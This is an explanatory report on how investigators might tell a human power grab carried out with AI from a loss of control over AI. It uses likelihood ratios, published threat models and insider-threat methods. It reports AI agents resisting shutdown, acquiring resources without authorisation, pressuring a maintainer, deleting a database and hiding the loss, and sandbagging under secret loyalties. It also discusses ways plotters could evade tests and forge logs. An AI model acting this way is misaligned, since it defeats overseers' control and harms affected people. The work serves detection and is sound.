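# Telling a human power grab carried out with AI from a loss of control over AI: the observable signals

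## The two explanations and what counts as a signal

AI systems sometimes end up with access, money or influence that they should not have. This has two broad explanations: a person is using the systems to gain power, or the systems are acting on their own, against the wishes of the people responsible for them. The two can look alike to an outside observer. Telling them apart draws on computer security, the methods organisations use against disloyal staff, and research into why AI models behave as they do.

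Suppose an AI company runs hundreds of agents on its own research. An agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a command line or a browser, so that it can take many steps by itself. The company's monitoring software raises an alert: several agents have administrator rights over the machines used to train its next model, and nobody approved the grant. The alert would be the same whether an executive had told the agents to get those rights, planning to put the next model to private use, or the agents had hit a permission error during an ordinary task and found a way around it.

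Engineers at a research lab affiliated with Alibaba first assumed that an AI agent's activity was the work of a human intruder, according to a second-hand account in Meyer's *When AI Goes Rogue*. They woke to a run of security alerts, including probes of the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The source was ROME, an agent they were training, and no prompt had asked for any of this activity. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes that developers routinely report such incidents, including models that attempt unauthorised actions or acquire unexpected resources, and that they keep the threshold for reporting low.

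### Power grabs, loss of control and the cases in between

In a human-directed power grab, a person or small group uses AI systems to gain control they have no legitimate claim to. Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* similarly distinguishes humans who use AI to seize power for themselves from AI systems that seize it. The definition specifies legitimacy because power over other people is not wrong in itself. Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who runs a team's training with the team's consent. It is harder to say what makes power illegitimate, but one plausible factor is whether the holder can use it against the interests of the people under it. An executive gaining influence by directing AI agents in the ordinary course of business is not enough to show a power grab.

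Loss of control means that AI systems act against the intentions of everyone entitled to direct them, and that those people cannot readily stop or correct the systems. Some official definitions are stricter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for systems "outside of anyone's control", where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The stricter wording suits planning for catastrophes, but it would exclude almost everything that investigators have been able to study. The question of who was in charge also matters just as much when an engineer shuts the system down after a day.

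The phrase "everyone entitled to direct them" is there because control is relative. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that one group can be in control of a situation in which another group has lost control. If an executive secretly redirects the company's AI agents to private ends, the board has lost control of them but the executive has not, so the event is a power grab. A thief who copies a model and runs it elsewhere is harder to classify, because everyone entitled to direct the model has lost control of it. But a person is still choosing the ends, so the theft counts as a power grab if the thief is seeking power.

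Some events have both causes. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong essay, points out that people who attempt a coup with AI would have to trust the systems to carry it out and could not easily use other humans to keep them in check, so systems with their own aims could very easily take the power for themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that loss of control could follow from a deliberate human decision to release highly agentic systems. The experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect loss of control, doubted that human-directed and autonomous activity can be cleanly separated. One expected many real incidents to fall in the middle, with a human handing over a broad task and an agent carrying it out by unauthorised methods nobody suggested.

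Negligence, where a person caused the conditions for an act but not the act itself, is the most mundane of these mixed cases. Bollinger and colleagues describe a coding agent at Amazon Web Services that had a routine bug to fix but instead deleted and rebuilt the production environment, causing a 13-hour outage. They attribute the failure to developers who let agents push code without review. Nobody wanted the outage, but a search for human involvement would certainly have found some.

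People who study insider threats, meaning harm from those an organisation has trusted with access, already have words for this. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, separates negligent insiders, who generally know the rules and ignore them, from accidental ones, who make a mistake. CISA's revised guide now covers AI and, according to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026), still counts malicious, negligent and unintentional conduct as insider threats. MITRE's *Our Approach* objects that "negligent" implies intent and blame, and instead divides non-malicious insiders into the negligent, the mistaken and the outsmarted. "Outsmarted" fits well for an operator (the person or organisation that deploys an AI system and sets its instructions) whose agent obeys commands hidden in a web page.

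*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) classifies all such cases as "unintentional harm" because the operator did not seek the outcome, regardless of how bad it was or who ends up responsible. One of its examples is an agent told to reduce customer cancellations, which discovers that guilt-laden messages work and escalates to harassment. Every case of this sort has a human name somewhere in the records, so an investigator who treats any name as proof that a person directed the harm will mistake these cases for deliberate ones.

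### Why the answer changes the response

If the agents in the scene acted alone, the company should quarantine the model by stopping every running copy, cutting the network connections, and keeping the files for study. If an executive directed them, the same quarantine removes only one tool, and the executive still has working passwords and other models to try. Reporting to management, the usual next step, can also alert that executive. But if the company investigates its staff discreetly and leaves the agents running to avoid tipping anyone off, agents that did act alone keep their administrator rights for more days.

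The conflict gets worse for states. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four crisis exercises at the research organisation RAND, in which current and former US officials and policy analysts played the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and the players did not know who was behind it. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt further Chinese moves, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks, and a government can hardly do both. Two-hour discussions of an invented scenario are evidence of what officials think they would need, not of what would work, but the two plans would clash whatever the details of the game.

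The players also looked for "no-regret" steps that make sense whoever is responsible, such as hardening critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. The company's equivalent would be to revoke the rights at once and copy the logs somewhere neither the agents nor any executive can edit them.

Even when no human is trying to seize power, a wrong diagnosis leads to the wrong response. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) recommends automatic circuit-breakers for accidental loss of control, which stops once someone breaks the links between the systems involved. He recommends planned escalation against an AI that is working to undermine control, because that AI adapts. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) gives a smaller-scale example in which someone poisons an agent's stored memory. The agent's behaviour looks like a fault in the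 model, so the operators retrain the model when they needed to quarantine the memory.

### The materials of evidence and who can see them

Six kinds of material come up again and again in investigations of this sort.

The *weights* are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training produces and that determine how a model responds. Anyone who has the weights has the model and can test it, but nobody can identify a motive just by reading the numbers. A developer could also hide a motive in the weights by training in a secret loyalty, a concealed disposition to advance the interests of a particular principal (the person or body an AI system serves). This would not require a written order.

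The *system prompt* holds the standing instructions an operator gives a model before any user speaks to it. It is the most obvious place to look for a human order, but it is easy to change and then restore.

The *transcript* is the record of an agent's instructions, reasoning and actions, and the results returned to it. It includes the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a criminological study of 18 incidents, treats the chain of thought as an account the system gives and not as a report of motive, even though it is in plain words and seems to give reasons. In one of the study's examples, the AI developer Anthropic attributed several incidents in July 2026 mainly to faulty test arrangements, partly because its models had written that they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models'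 reasoning had been biased towards that belief. This changed the explanation of the incidents but not the finding that the models had acted.

An *access log* lists which account used which system, and when. A *change history* lists changes to code, prompts or training data, with the account that made each one and often the account that approved it. Both record accounts rather than people, so an agent that has obtained an executive's password will appear in them as the executive.

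Lemieux and Abouzeid rate confidence about who acted separately from confidence about why. Their summary table has sixteen rows, some of which group several incidents. Thirteen rows have an unqualified "high" for who acted, and one has it for why. The first figure somewhat overstates how well investigators can identify who acted, because the study excluded incidents of human-directed misuse and so never had to distinguish misuse from loss of control. Even so, investigators are often surer about who acted than about why. In the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, they agree about which systems acted but disagree about the purpose.

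How much of this material anyone can examine depends on where they stand.

| Material | Victim, outside | Operator, inside | Independent investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access logs | Its own systems only | Its own systems only | Both sides' logs, if both hand them over |
| Transcript and chain of thought | No | Yes, if it kept them | Copies from the operator |
| System prompt and change history | No | Yes, and may be able to edit them | Copies from the operator |
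| Weights | Only if the developer has published them | Only if it is also the developer, or the weights are public | With the developer's consent or under legal compulsion |

The victim sees the damage and the traffic that caused it but, as *Who Owns This Agent?* points out, can't see the deployment behind that traffic or the instructions in it. Bollinger and colleagues sort traces into open, semi-open and closed by the access they require, and the most informative ones are closed. One of their interviewees thought it "deeply unlikely" that companies would share such data voluntarily.

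The operator has the best view and, in a power grab from the top, the strongest reason to misreport it. An independent investigator arrives late and has to work with whatever records the others kept, but can compare the two sets of access logs. Anyone trying to hide what happened would then have to falsify both sets, one of which they probably don't control.

### What makes an observation a signal

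A signal is an observation that is more probable under one explanation than under the other. Its strength is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if a person directed the systems divided by its probability if the systems acted alone. Multiplying the prior odds that a person directed the systems by this ratio gives the updated odds. An observation that is equally probable under both explanations has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged, even if it is alarming.

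Bollinger and colleagues write p(v | π, θ) for the probability of a behaviour v, given the observable surroundings π and the hidden properties θ of whatever is acting. They propose comparing an autonomous θ with a human-directed one in the same surroundings. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the behaviour under one θ divided by its probability under the other. Keeping π fixed matters because an action that is strange in one company's systems may be routine in another's.

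Take the scene at the AI company again, with even odds to start with. All the probabilities below are invented, to show the arithmetic.

| Observation | If a person directed it | If the systems acted alone | Ratio | Confidence in human direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator rights nobody approved | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 50% |
| A change signed with an executive's credentials, which no AI could have stolen | 0.3 | 0.01 | 30 | 97% |
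| The same change, where an AI could have stolen them | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 | 75% |
| No such change in the history (credentials safe from theft) | 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 41% |

The discovery that set off the alarm doesn't help distinguish the two explanations, because plotters want administrator rights and so do AI agents with a blocked task. The signed change gives odds of 30 to 1 in favor of a human plot, or about 97%. That ratio is high almost entirely because of the 0.01, the probability that an AI would produce the same trace without the executive. If the credentials could have been stolen and that figure rises to 0.1, the ratio drops to 3 and confidence to 75%, although the entry in the change history is identical. The security of the credentials is therefore part of the evidence. Failing to find a signed change (last row) moves the odds only a little, because in this example most plotters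 don't leave one.

The starting odds also matter. If someone starts out thinking human direction is ten times less likely than the agents acting alone, a likelihood ratio of 30 would move them to odds of 3 to 1 in favor of human direction. With a ratio of 3, they would still think the agents had probably acted alone.

Two mistakes are easy to make with this arithmetic. The first is counting the same evidence more than once. If ten changes are signed with the executive's credentials and each is treated as a separate signal with a ratio of 3, the combined ratio is about 59,000. But an AI that has stolen the credentials can sign ten changes about as easily as one, so the true ratio for the whole set stays close to 3. The second mistake is forgetting negligence. If a careless executive would sign a sweeping permission just as often as a scheming one, the signature has a ratio of 1 between carelessness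 and plotting, and only evidence about what the executive knew or wanted can separate them.

A human plotter can also forge the transcript to look like the work of an AI acting on its own, so that the AI gets the blame. Some traces that seem promising are easy for anyone to imitate. All three experts whom Bollinger and colleagues asked about round-the-clock activity were sceptical that it indicates an autonomous AI. A rogue system could operate only during office hours, and human attackers have been randomising their timing for years.

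Getting real probabilities is harder. Nobody can count how often plotters leave signed changes, because no AI-enabled seizure of power has been confirmed. In June 2026 Bollinger and colleagues could also find no confirmed loss-of-control incident to check their framework against. The available substitutes are smaller events in which someone had to work out who was in charge, including an espionage campaign, a chatbot with an altered instruction and an intrusion into another company's servers, along with experiments on models whose flaws the researchers planted themselves. The people and systems involved mostly had less to gain than someone seizing power would, and probably tried less hard to hide, so a trace that is easy to find in these cases may be missing from a real takeover.

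## Two published threat models and the traces they predict

The first candidates for signals come from attempts to describe a takeover in advance. *AI-enabled coups* by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, which the research organisation Forethought published in April 2025, describes a takeover by human plotters. *AI Loss of Control Risk* by Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, lists warning signs for loss of control. Each team wanted to spot its own threat early, not to distinguish it from the other, and most of the warning signs fit both.

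### Three ways to take power with AI

People who stage coups have always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to carry out policies, and any of these helpers can refuse or talk to a journalist. *AI-enabled coups* examines what happens when AI systems can do these jobs instead. It considers systems that outperform the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and describes three risk factors.

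*Singular loyalty* means that AI systems openly obey one leader. Heads of state and military commanders are best placed to arrange this because they can argue that military AI should follow the chain of command. A war scare would also make it easy for them to rush the systems into service. A chief executive could do the same with a company's AI agents.

The authors think executives at a leading AI developer are the most likely to give models a *secret loyalty*, though a government official, a senior employee or a foreign adversary might too. The loyalty could also spread from one generation of models to the next. An executive could tell the company's agents to build it into the next generation, which would build it into the one after, and eventually a descendant could control military drones. A person would have to give an order only at the first step. An investigator who examined the third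 generation would find AI systems tampering with other AI systems and no record of a person's involvement, which is what loss of control would look like.

*Exclusive access* means that one person or a small group can use much stronger AI than anyone else. An executive might demand unmonitored use of the best models because monitoring supposedly slows work or creates legal liability, and a head of state might cite national security. Senior figures can also direct computing power to their own projects. They could tell a model to do badly on tests of its abilities so that outsiders underestimate it.

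The three can reinforce each other, as in the paper's fictional scenario set in 2030. The head of a centralised American AI project replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He has them hide a loyalty to him in everything they build, including drones and tanks for the US military. Outside security tests find nothing. When the president moves towards war, combat robots surround the White House. Until that day, the only evidence outsiders could have found was administrative: who had left the project and whose instructions the AI systems followed.

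In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Davidson distinguishes power grabs by heads of state from those by company executives. A president who gradually removes the checks on presidential power does it openly and claims a legitimate reason for each step. There is little doubt about who is in charge, but people argue over whether the power is legitimate. Davidson's example is Venezuela, where it is hard to say on which day democracy ended. A company executive has no such public authority and would have to keep the plan secret. Evidence that helps tell a plot from a malfunction is therefore useful mainly in cases of secret loyalties and private access, and much less so when a head of state's robots obey openly.

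### What a plotter would leave behind

Davidson and his co-authors wrote about prevention, so they mostly describe what a plotter would do rather than what an investigator would find afterwards. In the table, "named" means they point to the evidence, in the report or in Davidson's interview. "Act named" means they describe only the act, and the trace is an inference from it.

| Risk factor | Trace | Status |
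|---|---|---|
| Singular loyalty | Standing instructions that put one person's orders first | Act named |
| Singular loyalty | Staff records showing that AI systems answering to one leader have replaced human developers | Act named |
| Secret loyalty | Suspicious code or training data in a model's development history | Named |
| Secret loyalty | Stored weights that fail a test invented later | Named (interview) |
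| Secret loyalty | Computing time used by a training stage nobody reported | Act named (interview) |
| Secret loyalty | Reviewers removed from the approval of code or training runs | Inferred |
| Exclusive access | An access list cut to a few names, with no monitoring of those who remain | Act named |
| Exclusive access | Computing power assigned to a leader's undisclosed project | Act named, except for the secrecy of the project |
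| Exclusive access | A model that does worse in official tests than in one person's private use | Act named |

The traces that the authors name outright are code, data and weights, all products of training. They are also the hardest for a plotter to get rid of. In the AXRP interview, Davidson imagines a company that trains a secret loyalty into a model and goes undetected for five years, until someone invents a better test and runs it on the stored weights. A careful plotter would therefore want to lock away or delete the weights and the training records. Missing files might be suspicious in themselves, although companies also delete old data for ordinary reasons.

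Davidson thinks a power grab could succeed with only a tenth of a military's AI systems disloyal, provided the other nine-tenths did nothing in the confusion. An auditor who tested ten systems at random would then miss all the disloyal ones about 35% of the time (0.9^10), even with a perfect test. The auditor would do better to trace the systems back to the few models they came from and test those.

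The administrative traces have a different weakness, because ordinary companies produce them all the time. The authors expect developers to restrict dangerous capabilities, even from their own employees. In 2026 Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos model to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. Suppose, for illustration, that a third of AI companies narrow an access list each year for innocent reasons, and that they would do so just as often in a year when their agents were misbehaving. Then finding a narrowed list can at most triple the odds of a plot relative to a malfunction, because even if every plotter narrows the list, the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by one third.

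Several of these traces can share a single cause, like the ten changes signed with one stolen password. A company that takes on a secret government contract might shorten the access list, assign computing power to a project with no public name, and exempt the project from normal review, all in one week and with the board's approval. An investigator would want to find out whether the board knew about the contract.

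Davidson also agrees in the interview that a company plotting a power grab would want to get its AI into the armed forces faster than its rivals, because a military that runs on several companies' systems is harder to seize. A company that only wanted more sales would also want to move faster than its rivals.

### The warning signs of loss of control

Tkeshelashvili and her co-authors borrowed their method from military intelligence. During the Cold War, American analysts listed things an enemy would probably do before attacking, such as moving troops, and then watched for them. An *indicator* is an item on the list, and an *indication* is evidence that it has happened. For example, "An AI system might copy itself to an outside server" is an indicator, and a log of a particular model doing so is an indication.

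Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count laboratory results as indications, as well as real emergencies. They include an experiment by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour. The researchers gave models a task and arranged for the computer to shut down partway through. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. Nobody lost control of anything important, but the result shows that a model can resist being switched off without anyone ordering it to.

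The list has seven indicators:

- *Scheming* is the covert pursuit of goals that the model's overseers don't share.
- *Manipulation* is the exploitation of vulnerable people or of places where oversight is weak.
- *Deception* is the systematic creation of false beliefs.
- *Self-preservation* covers resistance to shutdown, correction or replacement.
- *Unauthorised resource acquisition* means obtaining access, money, data or help beyond what the system is allowed.
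- *Goal misgeneralisation* is the competent pursuit of the wrong goal, which went unnoticed in training because it gave the right results there.
- *Model and behaviour drift* is a gradual loss of good behaviour over time. Its most worrying future form is a system that modifies itself.

The institute's list comes with five warning levels of increasing severity, above a level 0 for normal operation. At level 1, indications appear only in research and controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator. At level 3 there are multiple real incidents with a consistent pattern, or two or more indicators in the same system. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5 the controls have failed, attempts at correction don't work and the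 harm is national. In February 2026 the institute declined to say which level the world had reached.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) assigns three sets of incidents known by August to level 2. In the first, OpenAI models broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. In the second, Claude models reached the real systems of outside organisations during six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic searched, affecting three organisations in total. In the third, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, recorded 17 unsanctioned actions during its hacking tests, 15 of them by an agent running Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who rejected the code.

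The institute chose level 2 because the behaviour had moved from test environments into real systems and because all the incidents shared one indicator, unauthorised resource acquisition. That rating is hard to reconcile with the institute's own scale. In the same analysis, it found two indicators in the Hugging Face case, which is a criterion for level 3, and three in the British case, which is a criterion for level 4. The scale is unclear about whether meeting one criterion is enough or whether level 4 also requires widespread incidents and harm. The British testers reported no evidence of harm.

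A rating of level 2 or level 4 does not show who was in charge, though, because the scale measures how serious and how common the behaviour is. A chief executive's secretly loyal models could produce three indicators, conceal their actions and cause measurable harm, which would put a human plot at level 4 of a scale for loss of control.

### Which warning signs a human plot would share

The way the indicators are defined makes the overlap easy to miss. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues define unauthorised resource acquisition as "autonomous efforts" to obtain resources, which excludes a theft ordered by an executive. But they propose to detect it through unusual permission requests, unexpected network connections and attempts to move data out, none of which reveals whether the effort was autonomous. An investigator must therefore establish whether the AI acted on its own before applying the definition,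 although the indicator was supposed to help answer that question.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, similarly said that, as far as he could tell, an AI with a secret loyalty is "basically just the same thing" as one that pretends to share its developer's goals while pursuing its own. If he is right, behaviour alone will rarely show whether a human or the AI was in charge, so investigators will have to look at the instructions, the approvals and who gained. The seven indicators mostly support this.

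| Indicator | What an investigator might see | Would a plotter's AI do it too? | What could separate the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Odd connections, permission requests or data transfers | Yes | Whether someone with authority supplied or approved the resources |
| Deception | Different answers in tests and in real use | Yes | Whether one person gets honest answers |
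| Manipulation | Pressure on people who are vulnerable or poorly supervised | Yes | Whose interests the pressure serves |
| Scheming | Missing or invented reasoning | Yes | Whether the AI hides its plans from the suspected plotter as well |
| Self-preservation | Sabotaged shutdowns, copied weights, old behaviour returning after an update | Yes | Whether it also resists the suspected plotter |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradual decline, or changes to the model that no log records | Unlogged changes, yes; gradual decline, rarely | Who started the training job |
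| Goal misgeneralisation | Good results in training and bad ones in new settings | Rarely on purpose | The behaviour itself, which usually serves nobody |

The predicted traces match most closely for deception. The institute lists concealing abilities during a test as a worrying behaviour, and Davidson and his co-authors expect a plotter to order it. The two threat models differ in who is deceived. *AI-enabled coups* describes secretly loyal systems that work at full strength for their principal and deliberately underperform for everybody else. A model with goals of its own has reason to mislead the executive too. If a model consistently does better work for one person than for colleagues who make identical requests, that is evidence of loyalty to that person, though it doesn't prove that the person knows about it.

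Self-preservation also fits both explanations, since a plotter would want a model's loyalty to survive later training and so might build a model that goes back to its old behaviour after a safety update. If the same model refused a shutdown order from the suspected plotter, that would point to a loss of control, especially if the plotter had no reason to think anyone else would see the order. A public refusal is much weaker evidence, since a plotter could stage one.

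Drift covers two signals that should be treated separately. The institute treats unlogged changes to a model as a possible sign that an AI is modifying itself, but they could also result from someone on the training team secretly adding a stage to instill a loyalty, as Davidson suggests might happen. A slow, general decline in truthfulness points away from human direction, because a plotter would be unlikely to want it.

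Goal misgeneralisation does too, for much the same reason. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent on a video game in which the coin was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin to the middle, the agent ignored it and carried on to the right. An AI that damages a company by competently doing something useless to everyone probably isn't following a plotter's orders. It might still be a plotter's AI that has gone wrong, which would make it a mixed case.

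Safety test results can also help distinguish the two cases. Davidson points out in the interview that people who insert a loyalty into a model could train it to pass particular safety tests if they have access to the tests' code. An AI scheming by itself would have to work out how to pass them. So if a model does perfectly on the tests its trainers could see but badly on equally hard ones they couldn't, it looks as if someone deliberately trained it to pass. This is a modest signal, because developers can also accidentally train a model too closely to familiar tests.

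Davidson expects sophisticated secret loyalties to become possible before sophisticated scheming does, because a plotter could put a huge number of AI researchers to work on the problem. If he is right, an investigator who finds an elaborate hidden agenda early on should begin with a higher estimate of the chance that a person put it there. But simpler forms of test-awareness have already appeared without a plotter. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite September 2025 experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, in which models took fewer covert actions when they recognised a test.

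### Instructions and approvals

A person in authority can often get things by asking for them, but an AI acting alone usually can't and has to find another way. In the earlier example of the company whose agents hold administrator rights that nobody approved, an executive who wanted the agents to have those rights could probably have had an administrator grant them under some pretext. So if the agents got the rights by exploiting a software flaw, that suggests they acted alone. The evidence isn't very strong, because an executive who wanted no paperwork might also prefer the flaw. The reasoning fails for attacks on other organisations, where the executive has no authority and would also need to break in.

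One of the Claude incidents shows what a lack of human help can look like. To complete a hacking exercise, Claude set out to publish a software package on PyPI, the public library of Python software. It needed an account, which required an email address, which required a phone number. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, Claude tried and failed to get money for a phone number, then found a free email provider and registered that way. Anyone directing the attack could have given it an account in a few minutes. Such efforts are much more likely if nobody was helping, although a patient plotter could withhold help to preserve deniability.

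The instructions in that case also suggest carelessness rather than a plot. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected to the real internet. The institute was less sure about the other incidents. It asked what their prompts had said, because without them outsiders can't tell whether the cause was the model's behaviour or limits that people had written badly.

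A written prohibition can also help tell the two cases apart. In 2025 a coding agent deleted a company's live database after being told repeatedly to change nothing, then created more than 4,000 fake user records that hid the loss. If those instructions were sincere, nobody entitled to direct the agent wanted the deletion. But a plotter could put a prohibition in the official prompt and send the real order by another route, so an investigator needs to check every channel through which instructions could have reached the agent.

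Approvals are harder to interpret, because people had made important decisions in all the summer incidents. The institute found that in each one, some of the filters that block misuse were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents could reach the internet. Someone plotting a power grab would arrange the same conditions. In the British tests, however, staff had switched off the filters and allowed internet access as part of the testing. A human approval is therefore as weak a signal here as the careless executive's signature. The reason given for the approval, and whether the approver's superiors knew about it, would be stronger evidence.

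A suspected plotter's earlier opinion of the AI is also evidence. *AI-enabled coups* notes that people are less likely to attempt a coup with obviously misaligned systems. If an executive complained in private messages the month before that the agents kept ignoring orders, it is less believable that the executive had a plan that depended on their obedience.

### Who benefits

Asking who benefits seems like a good way to distinguish a human power grab from a loss of control over AI. People seize power for themselves or for a cause, so a human plot should have a beneficiary. An AI acting alone has no obvious reason to enrich a company's chief executive.

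Checking who gained is useful for testing a suspect identified by other means, but it hardly helps to find one, because somebody gains from almost everything. Suppose twenty people might plausibly come under suspicion, including executives, investors and the heads of rival firms, and each has an independent 10% chance of gaining by accident from whatever the AI did. The chance that at least one of them gains is 1 minus 0.9 to the twentieth power, or about 88%. Even if a human plot always has a beneficiary, finding one gives a likelihood ratio of only 1 divided by 0.88, or about 1.1. If investigators already had a reason to suspect a particular person who turns out to have gained, the ratio for that person's involvement is 1 divided by 0.1, or 10.

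Even the ratio of 10 assumes that an AI acting alone would favour the suspect only by accident. But an AI that wanted power could have good reason to help an executive, who can approve its requests and will take the blame if anyone notices. If this raises the chance of a self-directed AI favouring the suspect from 10% to 50%, the ratio falls from 10 to 2. These figures are invented, but they show why the test becomes less useful as AIs get better at strategy.

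The test would give only half the answer if the plotter's AI had goals of its own. In the AXRP interview, Davidson gives the example of a president who wrongly believes that a robot army is loyal. Until the robots turn, the president benefits, so an investigator who looked no further than who benefits would correctly identify the president as a plotter but miss the larger danger from the robots.

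Finding no beneficiary is weak evidence against a human plot, particularly early on. In the summer incidents, the agents seemed to be trying to finish their tasks, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, and no human gain is apparent beyond a better test result, which fits agents acting alone. But a secret loyalty could remain in military systems for years before the person it serves gives an order, and until then nobody would visibly gain. A plotter could also arrange for a rival to profit in order to shift suspicion.

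The beneficiary's behavior is usually more informative than the benefit. Someone who prepared for the event, say by drafting an announcement or moving money a week before, probably knew it was coming. An accidental beneficiary would have had no reason to prepare, and has a fairly good reason to report what happened. If the executive discovers that the company's agents now hold administrator rights and tells the security team the same afternoon, a plot becomes less likely, unless the change was about to be detected anyway. If the executive says nothing and starts using the rights, the event becomes a human power grab from that day on, regardless of who began it.

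## Insider-threat detection applied to people and to AI systems

An executive who quietly uses access rights that nobody approved is an insider threat. Organisations were looking for such threats long before AI agents existed. Because insiders already have legitimate access, security teams look for unusual uses of it.

### How organisations detect human insiders

The standard method starts with a baseline, a record of what each account normally does. *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) draws on more than 3,000 cases collected by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, all of which ended in a conviction or a finding of liability. It recommends recording when and where people work and which files and applications they open, then comparing each person with their own past behavior and with colleagues in the same job. Software raises an alert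 when an account departs from the pattern.

One busy week can distort the baseline if the recording period is too short, but a period that is too long may include misconduct and count it as normal. The guide describes a financial analyst who came to the office every Sunday and copied 20,000 mortgage applicants' records to a USB drive, selling more than two million records over two years. His employer noticed the weekend hours and took them for hard work. After a few months, the Sunday downloads would have looked routine against a baseline built from his own habits.

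Security teams also collect evidence about the person behind the account. The US National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) tells federal agencies to draw on travel records, reports of foreign contacts, financial disclosures and personnel files. Unexplained income may point to a motive, and a missed promotion may point to a grievance. The same files can also clear people. For example, a recent transfer may explain why someone is opening unfamiliar documents. On classified networks, agencies must also be able to record keystrokes and screens.

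Few companies publish how well their insider-threat detection works, but Google has. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes a system the company has used since 2018. When someone opens a document, the software compares the people who have previously opened it with the people that person works with, based on signals such as shared meetings, code reviews and managers. If the two groups have little in common, the access gets a high anomaly score. In a test, fifteen employees spent two weeks hunting for sensitive information outside their own work. If analysts had investigated the ten highest-ranked people each day, out of a workforce of more than 100,000, they would have found three or four of the fifteen.

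That keeps false alarms below 0.01% of the workforce a day, but it misses most of the attackers. The test also favoured the system, because the organisers had asked the volunteers to look outside their normal jobs. Facade can't detect someone misusing files that are part of their own work. It doesn't cover AI agents either, since they have no meetings or managers to compare.

### The case for treating AI models as insiders

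*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a policy memo written mainly at Apollo Research, argues that governments should treat the AI models they use as possible insiders. It notes that official definitions of insider risk cover someone who has authorised access and does harm with it, intentionally or not. AI models now have that access. They run on classified US military networks, and the military's GenAI.mil platform has more than 1.3 million users. In laboratory tests, models have also sabotaged work, attempted blackmail and hidden what they were doing. The memo concludes that the risk from a misaligned model in a government agency can be "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from a human insider.

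Most insider-risk rules were written for "a person", and the memo warns that they may therefore not cover AI models. It recommends testing each model adversarially in the setting where an agency will use it, monitoring it continuously, and adding controls that prevent harm even if the model evades both. It also recommends that agencies define in advance which behaviours would lead to a model losing its access.

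*We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a 2025 commentary by Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer for the British defence think tank RUSI, defines an insider as a person who betrays trust by misusing legitimate access. Martin and Mercer note that the definition also works for AI if "entity" replaces "person". They would keep the usual division between checks before granting access, such as vetting, and checks afterwards, such as monitoring. They say security staff already struggle to find reliable signs that a person is becoming an insider, and know even less about what to look for in an AI.

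Both pieces are about preventing harm, and comparing AI systems to human insiders is reasonable for that purpose, because a leaked file does the same damage whether a person or an AI leaked it. But an investigator can tell who was in charge only if the two kinds of insider leave different evidence.

### Where the evidence differs

People and AI agents often look the same in an access log because, as *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out, an agent using a person's credentials looks like that person. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes giving the agent its own identifier, so that each entry names both the agent and the person it is working for. In a 2026 industry survey cited in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their systems.

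Better labels would distinguish an employee from an agent, but they wouldn't show whether the employee wanted the agent to act. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proposes delegation records that link each action to the person whose authority the agent was using, whether or not that person intended the action. The National Insider Threat Task Force defines a "user" to include a process acting on behalf of an individual, so official monitoring rules may cover more agents than Apollo's memo suggests. But that definition also ties the agent's activity to the individual, which is misleading if the agent acted against that individual's wishes.

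When investigators look for a motive, much of what they would check in an employee doesn't exist for an AI model, which has no debts, foreign holidays or missed promotions. They can still check the people who might have directed the model, though finding nothing doesn't clear them. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of employees who steal data have visible money troubles, compared with 10% of other employees. Finding money troubles would quadruple the odds that an employee was behind the theft, while finding none would cut those odds by only about a third.

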